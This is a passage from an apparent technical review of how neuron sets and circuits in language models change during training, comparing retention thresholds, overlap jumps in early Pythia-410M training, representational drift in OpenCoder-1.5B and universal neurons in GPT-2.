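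Aljaafari and colleagues state the required duration in three slightly different ways: at least two steps, a two-step window and a three-step window. One definition adds that consolidation must come after a change point in the circuit's development. The dates they publish for two of the roles can't have followed that definition, because both roles consolidate at step 128, before the listed change points at steps 10,000 and 50,000.

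Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) also used a threshold of 0.6 in *Rewired or Gated?*, a study of instruction tuning. They compared the attention heads that base models and their instruction-tuned versions use when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. They counted a Jaccard index above 0.6 as high overlap and one below 0.3 as low. Two lists of ten heads must share at least eight to have high overlap, since eight shared heads give an index of 0.67 and seven give 0.54. Such thresholds are coarse for small lists, and one of their overlap figures, for Qwen-2.5-3B, is 0.60, on the boundary.

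| Study | Members compared | Interval | Threshold | Retention it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | 983 neurons | One training step | Below 0.50 is turnover | 50% |
| Wilam | 7,373 neurons | Usually thousands of steps | 0.70 of the ceiling or more is settled | 59%, if the ceiling is 0.84 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | 20 heads and MLP blocks | Neighbouring checkpoints | Jaccard of 0.6 or more is consolidated | 75% |
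| Pandere and colleagues | 10 heads | Before and after instruction tuning | Jaccard above 0.6 is high, below 0.3 is low | 75% and 46% |

A module that keeps 60% of its members over whatever interval a study uses has not turned over by Li and Li's rule, and it meets Wilam's threshold for settling. Its Jaccard index is 0.43, so it has not consolidated by Aljaafari and colleagues' rule. These results are compatible because the studies set different thresholds and use different terms for passing them.

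Pandere and colleagues registered their bands in advance. Wilam set the 0.70 threshold before he read the OpenCoder record, and he also planned in advance to repeat the analysis at every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. He later had to change other parts of the rule. Li and Li froze their thresholds in a written protocol and applied them unchanged to both runs, so they didn't adjust them for each run, but they may have chosen them after seeing some rosters. Aljaafari and colleagues chose 0.6 to balance detecting stability against ignoring small fluctuations.

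None of these numbers comes from a theory of how modules work. Such a theory would have to predict how many members can change before the model performs the task differently, which probably depends on whether a few neurons produce most of the module's effect. Wilam's 0.70 is a default carried over from a pilot study, but his range of alternatives at least shows whether the conclusion depends on that value.

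### Slow replacement below a per-step threshold

A threshold for consecutive steps can detect a sudden replacement, but it can miss a gradual one of any size. Among Li and Li's 117 cases for the winner pair, the lowest one-step retention was 72.7%. If every step kept that share, and departures were independent and permanent, retention after $n$ steps would be

$$R_n = 0.727^n$$

This gives 53% after two steps, 20% after five and 4% after ten. Almost all the original neurons are gone after ten steps, even though retention at each step is well above the 50% threshold. If each step kept exactly 50%, which would also pass, about one neuron in 983 would be left after ten steps.

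The same one-step figure can also come from a module that hardly changes in the long run. If 72% of the roster is a fixed core and the other places go to newly drawn neurons at every step, retention would be about 72.7% after one step, ten steps or a thousand. To distinguish this case from steady replacement, a researcher has to compare checkpoints separated by different numbers of steps.

Li and Li also compared the rosters at the start and end of the period. In one run, the rosters for the three determiner–noun tasks at step 85 retained 15.5%, 21.8% and 9.5% of their members from step 1, well above the 1% expected by chance. More than three-quarters of the original members were therefore missing from each roster, although no step for the winner pair had counted as turnover.

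If neurons that left a roster never returned, these figures would imply losses of only 2% to 3% at each step. Li and Li put one-step retention at 70 to 97 times chance, which means losses of roughly 3% to 30%, so some of the neurons that left must have come back. Part of this leaving and returning may be an artefact of the alternating measurement slots in that run, because every comparison of consecutive steps crossed from one slot to the other.

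Li and Li's figures for anchoring in the same run are much higher, at 53% to 64%, but anchoring requires only a positive score at step 1. A neuron can meet that requirement and still rank far too low for the roster.

The choice of reference checkpoint can also make circuits seem to settle when they haven't. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used a weighted Jaccard index to compare circuits during training with the circuit at the final checkpoint. The similarity rose slowly and stayed high at the end. But the index has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where the final circuit is compared with itself, and even a circuit that kept changing at a constant rate would look more and more like its final version. Comparing checkpoints that are a fixed distance apart avoids this problem.

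### False settling dates in the OpenCoder study

Wilam's first results included false settling dates, even though the noise ceiling and threshold were fixed in advance. His original rule compared each checkpoint with a later one. In one version, the later checkpoint had seen between 1.25 and 2 times as many tokens, and in the other, it came a fixed number of training steps later. Under both versions, some constructs counted as settled.

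The main cause was uneven spacing between the checkpoints being compared. More of the roster changes between checkpoints that are further apart. Median retention was 0.73 for partners at 1.2 to 1.35 times the tokens and 0.61 for those at 1.65 to 2.1 times. Near the end of the record, only close partners are available because more distant ones would lie beyond the last checkpoint, so retention rises even if the neurons are changing as before. Twelve constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, 1.527 trillion tokens. For one construct, retention from a single checkpoint was 0.611 against a partner at 1.56 times the tokens and 0.717 against one at 1.25 times, so the choice of partner alone determined whether retention was above 0.70. The fixed-step version had the same fault at another checkpoint, where it dated the settling of 13 constructs.

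A second error affected a short branch of training in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, gradually falls. The branch adds only 6% to the tokens already used in training, so its checkpoints are close together and nearly all the retention figures are above the threshold from the start. Under the rule, all 169 constructs counted as settled at the first checkpoint, even though none had been observed crossing the threshold.

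The third problem was the condition "stays there until training ends". The last point in a series meets it automatically because no points follow, so a single high value there is enough to set a date.

Uneven spacing also distorted Wilam's estimate of how fast rosters change. He had divided the turnover between distant checkpoints by the number of steps and concluded that change per 1,000 steps was roughly constant. But turnover does not grow in proportion to distance, because the same place in a roster can change more than once and some neurons return. Around 84 billion tokens, turnover beyond the noise was 19 percentage points over 1,000 steps and 53 points over 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Dividing the second figure by the distance gives at most about 1 point per 1,000 steps, far below the 19 points measured directly. When he compared pairs of checkpoints at similar distances instead, he found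 that the rate keeps slowing.

The corrected rule gives a settling date only if all of the following hold:

- Retention is below the threshold at one checkpoint or more before it crosses.
- At least two checkpoints follow the crossing.
- Both ways of choosing a partner give the same date.
- When partners are chosen by token count, retention stays above the threshold at every available distance, from the crossing to the end.

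The rule gives no verdict if a possible settling date falls within the last two checkpoints. Under these conditions, none of the 169 constructs has a settling date, but this does not show that each one failed to settle. With partners chosen by token count, 159 constructs received no verdict because a possible date fell within the last two checkpoints, and the other ten crossed the threshold only temporarily.

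A strict rule may report no settling date even when there is one, so Wilam tested the rule on artificial cases. He altered the measured series so that they settled at one of five dates between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, either abruptly or gradually, and added noise taken from other constructs. Each combination had 338 trials. The rule detected 99.1% to 99.4% of the abrupt settlings at every date. It detected at least 99.4% of the gradual ones at dates up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion, because those series were still approaching their final level when the record ended. In series without an artificial settling, it reported no dates.

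Given the test, the absence of dates is evidence against abrupt settling in most of the record and against gradual settling in roughly the first quarter. Gradual settling could still have occurred later in training, which ends at 2.03 trillion tokens. The rule also tends to date settling late, so any date it gave would be an upper bound. Wilam corrected the rule after seeing the data and tested it on the same series, so only another training run could show whether it works equally well elsewhere.

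### What a retention figure has to state

Wilam argues that a reading of neurons counts as a measurement only if it comes with a description of the prompts, a unit of noise, evidence that the numbers come from the model, and the smallest change it can detect. For retention, this means stating:

- the scoring rule, the prompts and the size of each roster, with the denominator if the sizes differ;
- the two checkpoints and the number of training steps between them;
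- the chance overlap, and the noise ceiling near those checkpoints;
- any correction for noise, and whether it subtracts or divides;
- any threshold, when the researchers chose it, and whether nearby values give the same verdict;
- for a claim that a module did or did not settle, the kinds of settling that the test could have detected.

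## The first 165 training steps of Pythia-410M

Li and Li scored every neuron in Pythia-410M at every training step, starting from the random initial weights, so a roster could not change and change back unseen between checkpoints. They trained the model twice from scratch and followed the second run for only 165 steps, or about 0.35 billion tokens at 2,097,152 (2²¹) tokens per step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained the original models for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, so 165 steps are about 0.12% of a normal run.

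The public Pythia checkpoints are too sparse for this kind of study. Early in training they exist only for steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, so a sudden change at step 19 would fall between the checkpoints for steps 16 and 32. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) retrained the four smallest Pythia models for the same reason.

At step 165, the model probably can't do Li and Li's tasks yet. Yao and colleagues found that none of their ten runs of Pythia-410M reached even 2% accuracy on subject–verb agreement by step 512, because the models chose the singular verb whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, median accuracy was 96.9%. Li and Li's main tasks test a different kind of agreement, but the model probably hasn't mastered that by step 165 either. Li and Li's rosters therefore show which neurons push the model towards the right answer while that push is still weak.

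Li and Li chose 14 of the tasks that Han and colleagues used: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning. Most of their results concern three of the language tasks, which test whether a noun agrees with the determiner before it ("this", "that", "these" or "those").

| Task | Prompt and answer | Changed prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | This hat disgusts that → boy | This hat disgusts those → boys |
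| Irregular noun | Grace noticed that → axis | Grace noticed those → axes |
| Adjective | All guests had broken this bad → dish | All guests had broken these bad → dishes |

### Overlap before any learning

At step 0, the rosters for the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15.3% of their members, or about 150 of 983 neurons. Each shared less than 3% with the adjective roster. The model had learned nothing yet, so the difference must come from the prompts, the architecture and the scoring method. Li and Li call the pattern "pre-carved", but they say that there are no circuits to describe at this point and leave the cause of the pattern open.

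The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of it. Li and Li measure activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the determiner in the regular and irregular tasks and the adjective in the adjective task. The determiner differs between the two prompts, while the adjective, here "bad", is the same in both. Biderman and colleagues describe the attention heads and the MLP in each Pythia layer as working in parallel from the same input. The first layer's MLP (layer 0) therefore receives only the current token's vector, with no information from the surrounding words.

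At "bad", then, every neuron in layer 0 has exactly the same activation in both prompts. The activation difference in the attribution formula is zero, so no neuron from that layer can be on the adjective roster. Li and Li likewise found an attribution of exactly zero throughout layer 0 for the adjective task. The other two tasks had 39% to 45% of their rosters in that layer. Changing "that" to "those" alters a given layer-0 neuron's activation by the same amount in both of these tasks, because neither the earlier words nor the token's position affects the layer's input. A neuron that responds very differently to the two determiners is therefore more likely to be on both rosters.

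One of Li and Li's experiments is hard to fit into this explanation. When they inserted a random word between the determiner and the noun, the number of roster members in layer 0 fell only from 428 to 409. If the inserted word was the same in both prompts of a pair, the number should have fallen to zero, as it does with an adjective. If the words differed, the result fits the explanation. Li and Li list the difference between the random-word and adjective results as an unsolved problem.

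The adjective task also supplies the 4.2% baseline by which every overlap is divided. The regular and irregular rosters overlap by 3.6 times this baseline at step 0 and by 12.7 times at step 85. The adjective task is a questionable reference for these two tasks, because it cannot have members in layer 0 and they have about 40% of theirs there. The 4.2% figure is still reasonable, because two rosters that each drew 40% of their members at random from layer 0 and the rest at random from the other layers would also share about 4%. The 15.3% overlap at step 0 is well above that, as one would expect if the two tasks favour the same neurons within layer 0.

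*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several standard methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The step-0 overlap is reproducible, but that doesn't make it a module. At step 1, the overlap was 14.0% in one run and 14.2% in the other. Its size varied little across different random starting weights, but the shared neurons differed, so "pre-carved" cannot mean that particular neurons are destined for a task. Any effect of training in the later measurements has to be judged against a baseline of about 15%.

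### The two overlap jumps

In the second run, the overlap between the regular and irregular rosters stayed between 13% and 16% for the first 17 steps. It rose by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19, then varied between 24% and 44%. It rose by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80, then ranged from 53% to 61%. The first run followed a similar course, with rises of 8.0 points at steps 23–25 and 14.2 points at steps 74–75.

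To judge whether a rise is unusual, Li and Li compare it with the ordinary variation from one step to the next. They take the median absolute deviation of the step-to-step changes in overlap and multiply it by 1.4826, which gives the standard deviation σ if the changes are normally distributed. The value of σ depends heavily on which steps they include. It is 0.0075, or about seven neurons, for the first 17 steps, and 0.0249, or about 24 neurons, for the whole run, because the overlap fluctuates much more after step 18. The second jump added about 151 neurons to the shared set, which is 20.4 times the first σ and 6.2 times the second.

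The whole-run figures for the other events in the table come from dividing each change by 0.0249.

| Steps in the second run | Change in overlap | Neurons | σ from steps 1–17 | σ from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 | +0.067 | 66 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Around 23 | +0.074 | 73 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| 79–80 | +0.154 | 151 | 20.4 | 6.2 |
| 114–116 | −0.151, then +0.149 | 148, then 146 | 20.0, then 19.8 | 6.1, then 6.0 |

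Compared with the calm steps just before it, which are the more natural baseline for the first jump, something clearly changed at step 19. The jump is unremarkable by the whole-run calibration, since chance alone would produce about one change of at least 2.7σ in either direction among 165 normally distributed changes. For the second jump, the early steps are a poor baseline because the overlap had been fluctuating strongly for sixty steps by then. The fairer figure is 6.2σ, which is still large.

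Describing the change as two jumps is a simplification. The rise around step 23 was slightly larger than the first jump, so the first transition looks more like a series of rises over several steps. The swing at steps 114–116 was about as large as the second jump but reversed within two steps, and Li and Li have no explanation for it. A large one-step change therefore may not last. Better evidence for the second jump is that the overlap stayed in a higher range for at least several steps afterwards. The alternating measurement slots in this run could have exaggerated the change at step 80, but they alone could not have kept the overlap high at both odd and even steps.

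Li and Li don't know what triggered the jumps. The learning rate was rising from 0.000002 towards 0.00009, so larger updates might have caused larger changes in the rosters. The learning rate was 3.33 times as high at the second jump as at the first, and the second jump was 2.36 times as large. Over the whole run, the learning rate correlated only weakly with the size of changes (0.216). Li and Li did not test the explanation directly by training a model with a different schedule.

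The training text could also have caused the jumps in overlap. The two runs used the same data stream, and Li and Li attribute a spike in the loss at step 108 to the data because spikes of the same shape appeared at the same steps in both runs. The overlap jumps came about five steps apart in the two runs, so a single unusual batch is unlikely to have caused them, but a longer stretch of unusual text could have.

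Some of the growth in overlap was not specific to the two grammar tasks. Li and Li also compared rosters across domains, apparently over the same period. The Jaccard index rose from 0.06 to 0.18 between syntax and physical reasoning, and from 0.02 to 0.06 between syntax and social reasoning. Overlap between these unrelated domains thus roughly tripled, while overlap between the closely related regular and irregular tasks grew about fivefold, from 0.075 to 0.37. During these steps, the model seems to have relied increasingly on the same neurons across domains, with an additional increase for the related pair.

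Physical-reasoning tasks, by contrast, hardly formed a group. In 81 of the first 85 steps, their overlap with one another was close to their overlap with other tasks. The exception was a brief rise at steps 19–23, when the elasticity and buoyancy rosters shared 40% to 50% of their members. This rise began just as the grammar overlap first jumped, so a change that affected the whole model may have caused both.

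Li and Li interpret their results to mean that tasks come to share more neurons than the baseline only in domains the model is learning. Their estimate of each neuron's contribution to the loss supports this for language, where the total became steadily more negative (the direction of learning), while the totals for physical and social reasoning stayed flat. But this compares only three domains, one that was being learned and two that were not. Language could differ from the other two for many reasons, including that its prompts end on the word that matters.

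### Turnover and the persistent core

Li and Li found no turnover for the regular and irregular tasks by their one-step threshold, but they don't say which comparisons make up the 117 cases behind this finding. Comparing every consecutive pair of steps from 1 to 85 for two tasks would give 168 cases, so some comparisons must be missing. The 117 cases cannot include step 108, because both disputed retention figures for the irregular task at that step, 49.3% and 57.0%, are well below the reported minimum of 72.7%. The finding therefore applies to an earlier part of training. The adjective task had one case of turnover, at step 79 (49.6%), immediately before the largest jump in overlap.

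Over longer intervals, the membership of the shared set changed a great deal. During the first jump and the steps around it, the set grew by 121% in the first run and kept 44% of its old members. In the second run, it grew by 71% and kept 60%. In both runs, most of the neurons in the set afterwards were new.

For the second run, Li and Li also traced every neuron that was in the shared set at any point between steps 1 and 85. There were 2,303 of them, although the set never held more than about 600 at once.

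| Membership of the shared set | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Present at step 24 and at step 80 | 165 |
| Present at step 24, gone by step 80 | 240 |
| Absent at step 24, present at step 80 | 353 |
| At least three entries or exits | 1,124 |
| None of these | 421 |

The definitions allow a neuron to belong to more than one class, but the counts add up to 2,303, so each neuron seems to have been counted once. If so, the first two rows give 405 shared neurons at step 24, and the first and third rows give 518 at step 80. These are 41% and 53% of a roster, which agrees with the overlaps reported for those parts of the run. The 1,124 must then have been absent at both steps. Some of the 165 may have come and gone too, because they only had to be present on two occasions.

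On this reading, 165 of the 405 neurons in the shared set at step 24 (about 41%) were also in it at step 80, when the set had 518 neurons. That is far more than the two or so neurons that random sets of these sizes, drawn from the whole model, would have in common. If the random sets are drawn only from the 2,303 neurons that were ever in the shared set, the expected overlap rises to about 91. The observed overlap is less than twice that, so there is a modest persistent core.

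Li and Li claim that these 165 neurons made up at least 90% of the shared set from step 24 onwards, apart from dips such as 56% at step 35. Their own counts contradict this, since the 165 were 41% of the set at step 24 and 32% at step 80. Perhaps the 90% is instead the share of the 165 that were in the set at a given step. That share would be 100% at steps 24 and 80 by definition and could well have fallen to 56% in between. If so, the 165 stayed in the set fairly consistently, but most of the set at any time consisted of other neurons.

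A neuron counts as in-and-out if its membership changed three times in 85 steps, so entering, leaving and entering again is enough. The count of 1,124 is also probably inflated, by an unknown amount, because the measurement slots alternate and a neuron that qualified in only one slot would appear to enter or leave at every step.

### Anchoring

Li and Li argue that training amplifies tendencies that neurons already have. As evidence, they cite anchoring, their term for the share of neurons in a final roster that had positive attribution at step 1. Anchoring was 79% in the first run, and 52.7%, 64.3% and 62.4% for the three determiner tasks in the second run.

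These figures come without a chance baseline. Attribution can be positive or negative, so if the signs at step 1 were evenly split and unrelated to later membership, about 50% of a final roster would have started positive. For 983 independent neurons, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 percentage points, which makes the 52.7% barely distinguishable from chance. The 62% and 64% are clearly above chance, but the excess amounts to only about one neuron in eight. The 79% is stronger evidence, but it comes from one run.

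Under the same definition, the anchoring figure of 4.8% for the adjective task at step 165 would mean that 95% of the roster had zero or negative attribution at step 1. This is strange, because 62.4% of the roster for step 85 had positive attribution at step 1. The 4.8% may instead count neurons that were already on the roster at step 1, which is a much stricter condition. By that count the figure at step 85 was 9.5%, so a further fall to 4.8% would be unsurprising.

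Roster membership is the better test of whether early tendencies persist, because its chance level is known. The concentration in layer 0 raises that level from 1% to about 4%. Retention from step 1 to step 85 is still well above this, at 15.5% for the regular task and 21.8% for the irregular one, so early rank predicts later membership.

### Gradient supply

Some tasks may gain shared neurons while others do not because training puts more pressure on the neurons of the successful tasks. Li and Li measured this pressure by adding up the sizes of the gradients that reach each neuron in a group. The adjective roster received 0.44 times as much as the neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks early in the run, and 0.37 times as much later. In random groups of the same size the ratio was much closer to 1, and the observed ratio was 9.5 to 11.5 standard deviations below theirs at every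 step.

Whether the winners' advantage grows depends on the measure. When Li and Li used gradients computed on the tasks themselves, the advantage was larger but shrank slightly, from 4.37 to 4.19.

The advantage did not lead to larger weight changes. The updates to the two groups were about equal in size, and so were their weights, whose size changed by less than 1% over the run. The optimiser accounts for at least part of this. Li and Li trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are, so a weight whose gradients are always twice as large as another's does not move twice as far. The updates can still differ in direction and consistency, which measures of size don't capture.

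The location of the neurons may also explain some of the gap. The winning tasks' groups include many neurons in layer 0 and the adjective group has none, so a difference in typical gradient size between layers would appear as a difference between tasks. Random groups of the same size do not remove this effect unless they also have the same distribution over layers. Li and Li also suggest, but have not tested, that the ratio may just follow how often the three constructions occur in the training text. Nor have they tested whether the adjective task gains neurons when the gradients are equalised.

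The adjective task's neurons began to reduce its loss from about step 92, at roughly a tenth of the rate for the winners, so the initial view that the task was permanently shut out of learning was wrong. By then, the task's group of neurons had formed in layers 1 to 3, the first layers where attention could have supplied information about the determiner.

Han and colleagues favour the idea that modules form to stop unrelated computations from interfering with each other. Li and Li argue against it because the pattern exists before training and signs of conflict appeared in only one of their runs. In that first run, the gradients of the two tasks agreed less than in a random control while the shared set was expanding, and agreement recovered after the set had shrunk. In the second run, the dips were a third to a half as deep and never significantly below the control. These results count against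 interference as the source of the overlap at step 0, but less strongly against interference as a reason for language and reasoning to separate later, because those domains were still becoming more alike when the measurements ended or had not begun to be learned.

### How far two runs can support these findings

*Pre-carved Niches* is a preprint, and its evidence about change during training comes from two runs of one small model. Li and Li intended the runs to differ in numerical precision, with 16-bit numbers in the first and 32-bit in the second. They cannot confirm that this was the only difference, because the random seed, learning-rate schedule and batches may also have differed. The agreement between the runs is useful evidence that the overlap jumps recur. The runs disagree on anchoring and gradient conflict, and there is no way to tell which difference in training was responsible.

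The detailed results on overlap and membership also come from a single grammatical construction, and the design of its prompts directly affects the rosters. Li and Li disclose that two audit files cited in the analysis reports are missing from the project directory, and that the full tables for 40 steps of the first run had not been copied into it.

They plan to repeat the early steps with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, in which they expect the physical-reasoning tasks to start forming a group. They fixed the criteria in advance, including at least one lasting overlap jump of 5σ or more, with σ calculated only from the quiet steps before the jump. By that measure, even the first rise in the small model would pass, although it is 2.7σ when measured against the whole run.

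## Large neuron sets over the rest of pre-training, and why they keep changing

Li and Li's detailed record ends at step 165. The record Wilam analysed follows OpenCoder-1.5B from step 1,000 to about step 485,000, so most of it covers training after the model has learned Python's basic grammar.

He took his question from neuroscience. In mice, the neurons that respond to a place, a smell or an image gradually change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) lists the hippocampus and the parietal, olfactory and visual cortices among the regions where researchers have observed it.

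Before reading the OpenCoder record, Wilam wrote down the assumption that the rosters of most constructs would stop changing within the two trillion tokens. His checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart up to 84 billion tokens, and then 5,000 to 91,000 steps apart. The learning rate stayed at 0.0003 throughout, so a falling learning rate could not have made the rosters look settled.

### Performance, reliance and membership

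Wilam measured performance as the loss at positions where Python's grammar largely decides the next token. For example, a colon has to follow `for x in y`, and `in` usually follows `for x`. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such positions, and they provide 24 series of measurements. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, measured in nats. Where only one token is possible, OpenCoder's loss is about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%.

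Between 4.19 billion and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 of the 24 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20, rose in four and fell in none. Under the strictest of the nine definitions of "flat" that Wilam tried, the loss rose in most series. So performance at these positions stopped improving within the first 4% of training.

That doesn't always mean the model had mastered the task. Where it has to repeat a name introduced earlier, such as the `x` inside the loop, the loss fell from 6.0 to 2.5 nats and levelled off well above the best possible value. After `for x`, however, the model had nothing left to learn, because its loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats and predicting only from how often each continuation occurs in the prompts would give 0.571.

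To measure how much the model relies on a roster, Wilam removed all 7,373 neurons on it and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing a random set of the same size. The table gives the median difference over the 16 constructs.

| Tokens seen | Extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with a positive effect | Constructs whose roster did more damage than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
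| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The model clearly depends on the rosters, but the evidence that this dependence keeps growing is weaker after 84 billion tokens than before, because the last two intervals overlap almost completely and the counts of constructs don't change. The size of the effect depends on how Wilam standardises the activations. With a simpler method that ignores token type and position, the final figure is 0.73 nats, though the trend goes in the same direction.

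Reliance grew even though most constructs' raw responses shrank over training. One possible reason is that the neurons' output weights grew. Their overall size rose by 83% in layer 12, the only layer whose weights Wilam measured, so a smaller activation could still add more to the residual stream.

Membership followed a third course. The table gives Wilam's figures for turnover beyond the 16% that comes from the prompts alone.

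| Distance between checkpoints | Part of training | Excess turnover at the start | Excess turnover at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4.19 to 84 billion tokens | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | From 84 billion tokens | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | From 84 billion tokens | 0.53 | 0.35 |

With the 16% added back, a typical roster at 84 billion tokens kept about 44% of its members over the next 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Near the end of training, a typical roster kept about 54% over the same number of steps. This slowdown in turnover is real. The largest excess turnover that the method could show stayed between 0.73 and 0.80, so the rosters had not run out of members to replace.

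None of the 169 constructs settled according to Wilam's corrected rule, but the rule can't detect gradual settling late in training. Turnover was still slowing when the record ended, so the neuron sets might settle in a longer run.

The result does not depend on the 5% cutoff. Wilam repeated the analysis with six cutoffs, giving sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no construct's set settled at any of them. Over the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps, each set changed by 92.5% to 96.4% of the maximum possible. He also compared the scores of all 147,456 neurons without a cutoff, and their rate of change also slowed without the scores settling. But his smallest sets are far larger than the few dozen neurons that Yao and colleagues follow, so he could have missed a small stable group at the very top of the ranking. There is a slight hint of one, because the highest-scoring neurons kept their relative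 order a little better than the others over long intervals (a rank stability of 0.85 against 0.82).

### Removing an old roster from the finished model

Under lock-in, the same neurons keep serving a construct, so removing its early set of neurons from the finished model should do about as much damage as removing its current set.

Wilam tested this at the end of training by removing the rosters recorded at 84 billion tokens, which he had for 14 constructs. By then, only 14% of the old members were still on the current roster, hardly more than the 13% that the rosters of two different constructs typically share. Removing the old roster raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set (interval −0.01 to 0.42). The difference was positive for ten of the 14 constructs (p = 0.09), so Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old roster from that of removing a random set.

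This result alone is weak evidence that the old neurons had stopped mattering, because the interval extends to 0.42 nats and the current rosters have an effect of 0.40. But in a direct comparison, the old roster's effect was 0.28 nats smaller than the current one's, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.77, and it was smaller for 11 of the 14 constructs. Most of the model's dependence had therefore moved to other neurons. Four of the 14 constructs may be exceptions, because their old rosters still did more damage than every random set.

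A random set of neurons may also be too weak a comparison. Neurons selective for one Python construct may matter more than average for code in general, so removing them could do extra damage even if they no longer served that construct. Removing the neurons selected for a different construct, as Han and colleagues did with their tasks, would show how much of the 0.14 nats is specific to the original construct.

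Each construct stayed easy to decode while its neurons changed. A linear probe classified whether the construct was present with a median accuracy of 99.8% to 99.9% at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* offers a theoretical explanation of how a network can keep its performance while its neurons change like this. It analyses networks that continue to learn under noise, and finds that the output weights keep adjusting to changes in the hidden layer. In a simulation with the output weights frozen and the hidden weights drifting at random, performance fell sharply. Stable performance in such a network therefore depends on continued learning, even after the loss stops falling.

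### Neurons that leave and return

Turnover figures count neurons that are new to a construct's roster together with those returning to it. Wilam counted 18,034,712 cases in which a neuron left a construct's roster between neighbouring checkpoints, an average of about 3,100 per roster each time. In 57% of these cases, the neuron returned to the same roster at a later checkpoint. Among comparison neurons that were off the roster at the same time, only 17% joined it later. The median absence was 10,000 steps.

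Small fluctuations around the cutoff can't explain most of these departures and returns. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between its scores on two sets of prompts, and these neurons were still 3.3 times as likely to return as the comparison neurons. The fall was often modest, though, as about a third of the neurons that left were still in the top 10%.

The rosters themselves did not recur. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's roster was most similar to an adjacent checkpoint's. Rosters from two different checkpoints were never as similar as rosters from two sets of prompts at the same checkpoint. This rules out the possibility that the model switches between a few fixed groups of neurons, at least if each group stays in use long enough to appear at more than one checkpoint.

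Wilam describes the result as a changing sample from a persistent pool of neurons that can serve the construct. A rough calculation suggests that this pool would have to be very large. If each roster were a random draw of 7,373 neurons from a fixed pool, two rosters far apart in training would share 14% of their members only if the pool had about 53,000 neurons, more than a third of the model's neurons. If some neurons were more likely to be drawn than others, the pool would have to be larger still. It could be smaller if its members gradually changed, but then it would not be fully persistent. Either way, the pool is a poor candidate for the module, because a neuron's membership in it is little evidence of whether the model currently uses that neuron for the construct.

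### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Some neurons appear far more stable than these sets. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five copies of GPT-2 Small, each trained from different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 5 million tokens of text and looked for neurons that respond to the same text in different copies.

Each neuron's activations in one copy are correlated with those of every neuron in another copy, and then with random mixtures of the second copy's neurons. The mixtures show how well the neuron matches arbitrary combinations of neurons. A neuron counts as universal if its best correlation with a real neuron exceeds its best correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5.

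By this definition, 4.74% of neurons were universal at step 100,000, 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000. More than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This is strong persistence, because the figure would be about 6% if universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable.

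The 80% figure is also much higher than the figures for OpenCoder, where rosters kept roughly 31% to 49% of their members over 50,000 to 100,000 steps. But Nandan and colleagues measured the persistence of universal neurons, which are defined by having a close counterpart in another model, regardless of task or what they respond to. The counterpart can also be a different neuron at each checkpoint. A neuron that responded to dates at step 100,000 and to surnames at step 200,000 would count as persistent if it had a good match both times. Such neurons may be rare, but the 80% figure could include some.

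The selection also favours stable neurons. If training from different starting weights repeatedly produces a neuron with the same behaviour, the data and architecture probably constrain that behaviour strongly, so further training is less likely to change it. Nandan and colleagues did not follow the other 94% of neurons, which have no such counterpart. Because their three checkpoints were 100,000 steps apart, they also could not detect a neuron that lost its universal status and regained it between checkpoints. More than half of the neurons that left a roster in OpenCoder did come back.

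Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect, which is hard to believe because these make up 94% of the model's neurons. They mention "control" neurons in their method, so they may have removed a smaller sample. The two studies are compatible if a minority of neurons have strongly constrained roles and keep them, while most neurons in a large set join and leave it during training. Checking this would require finding the universal neurons in a model whose neuron sets are also known.

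### Features that persist across checkpoints

A model's features may be more stable than its neurons. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in the same layer's activations from several checkpoints. It turns them into a single list of feature strengths and reconstructs every checkpoint's activations from that list. Each checkpoint has its own set of output directions, so the same feature can correspond to a different direction in the residual stream at each checkpoint.

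To see when a feature matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimated its indirect effect at each checkpoint, which is how far the model's preference for the correct verb falls when the feature is set to zero. They then calculated the checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

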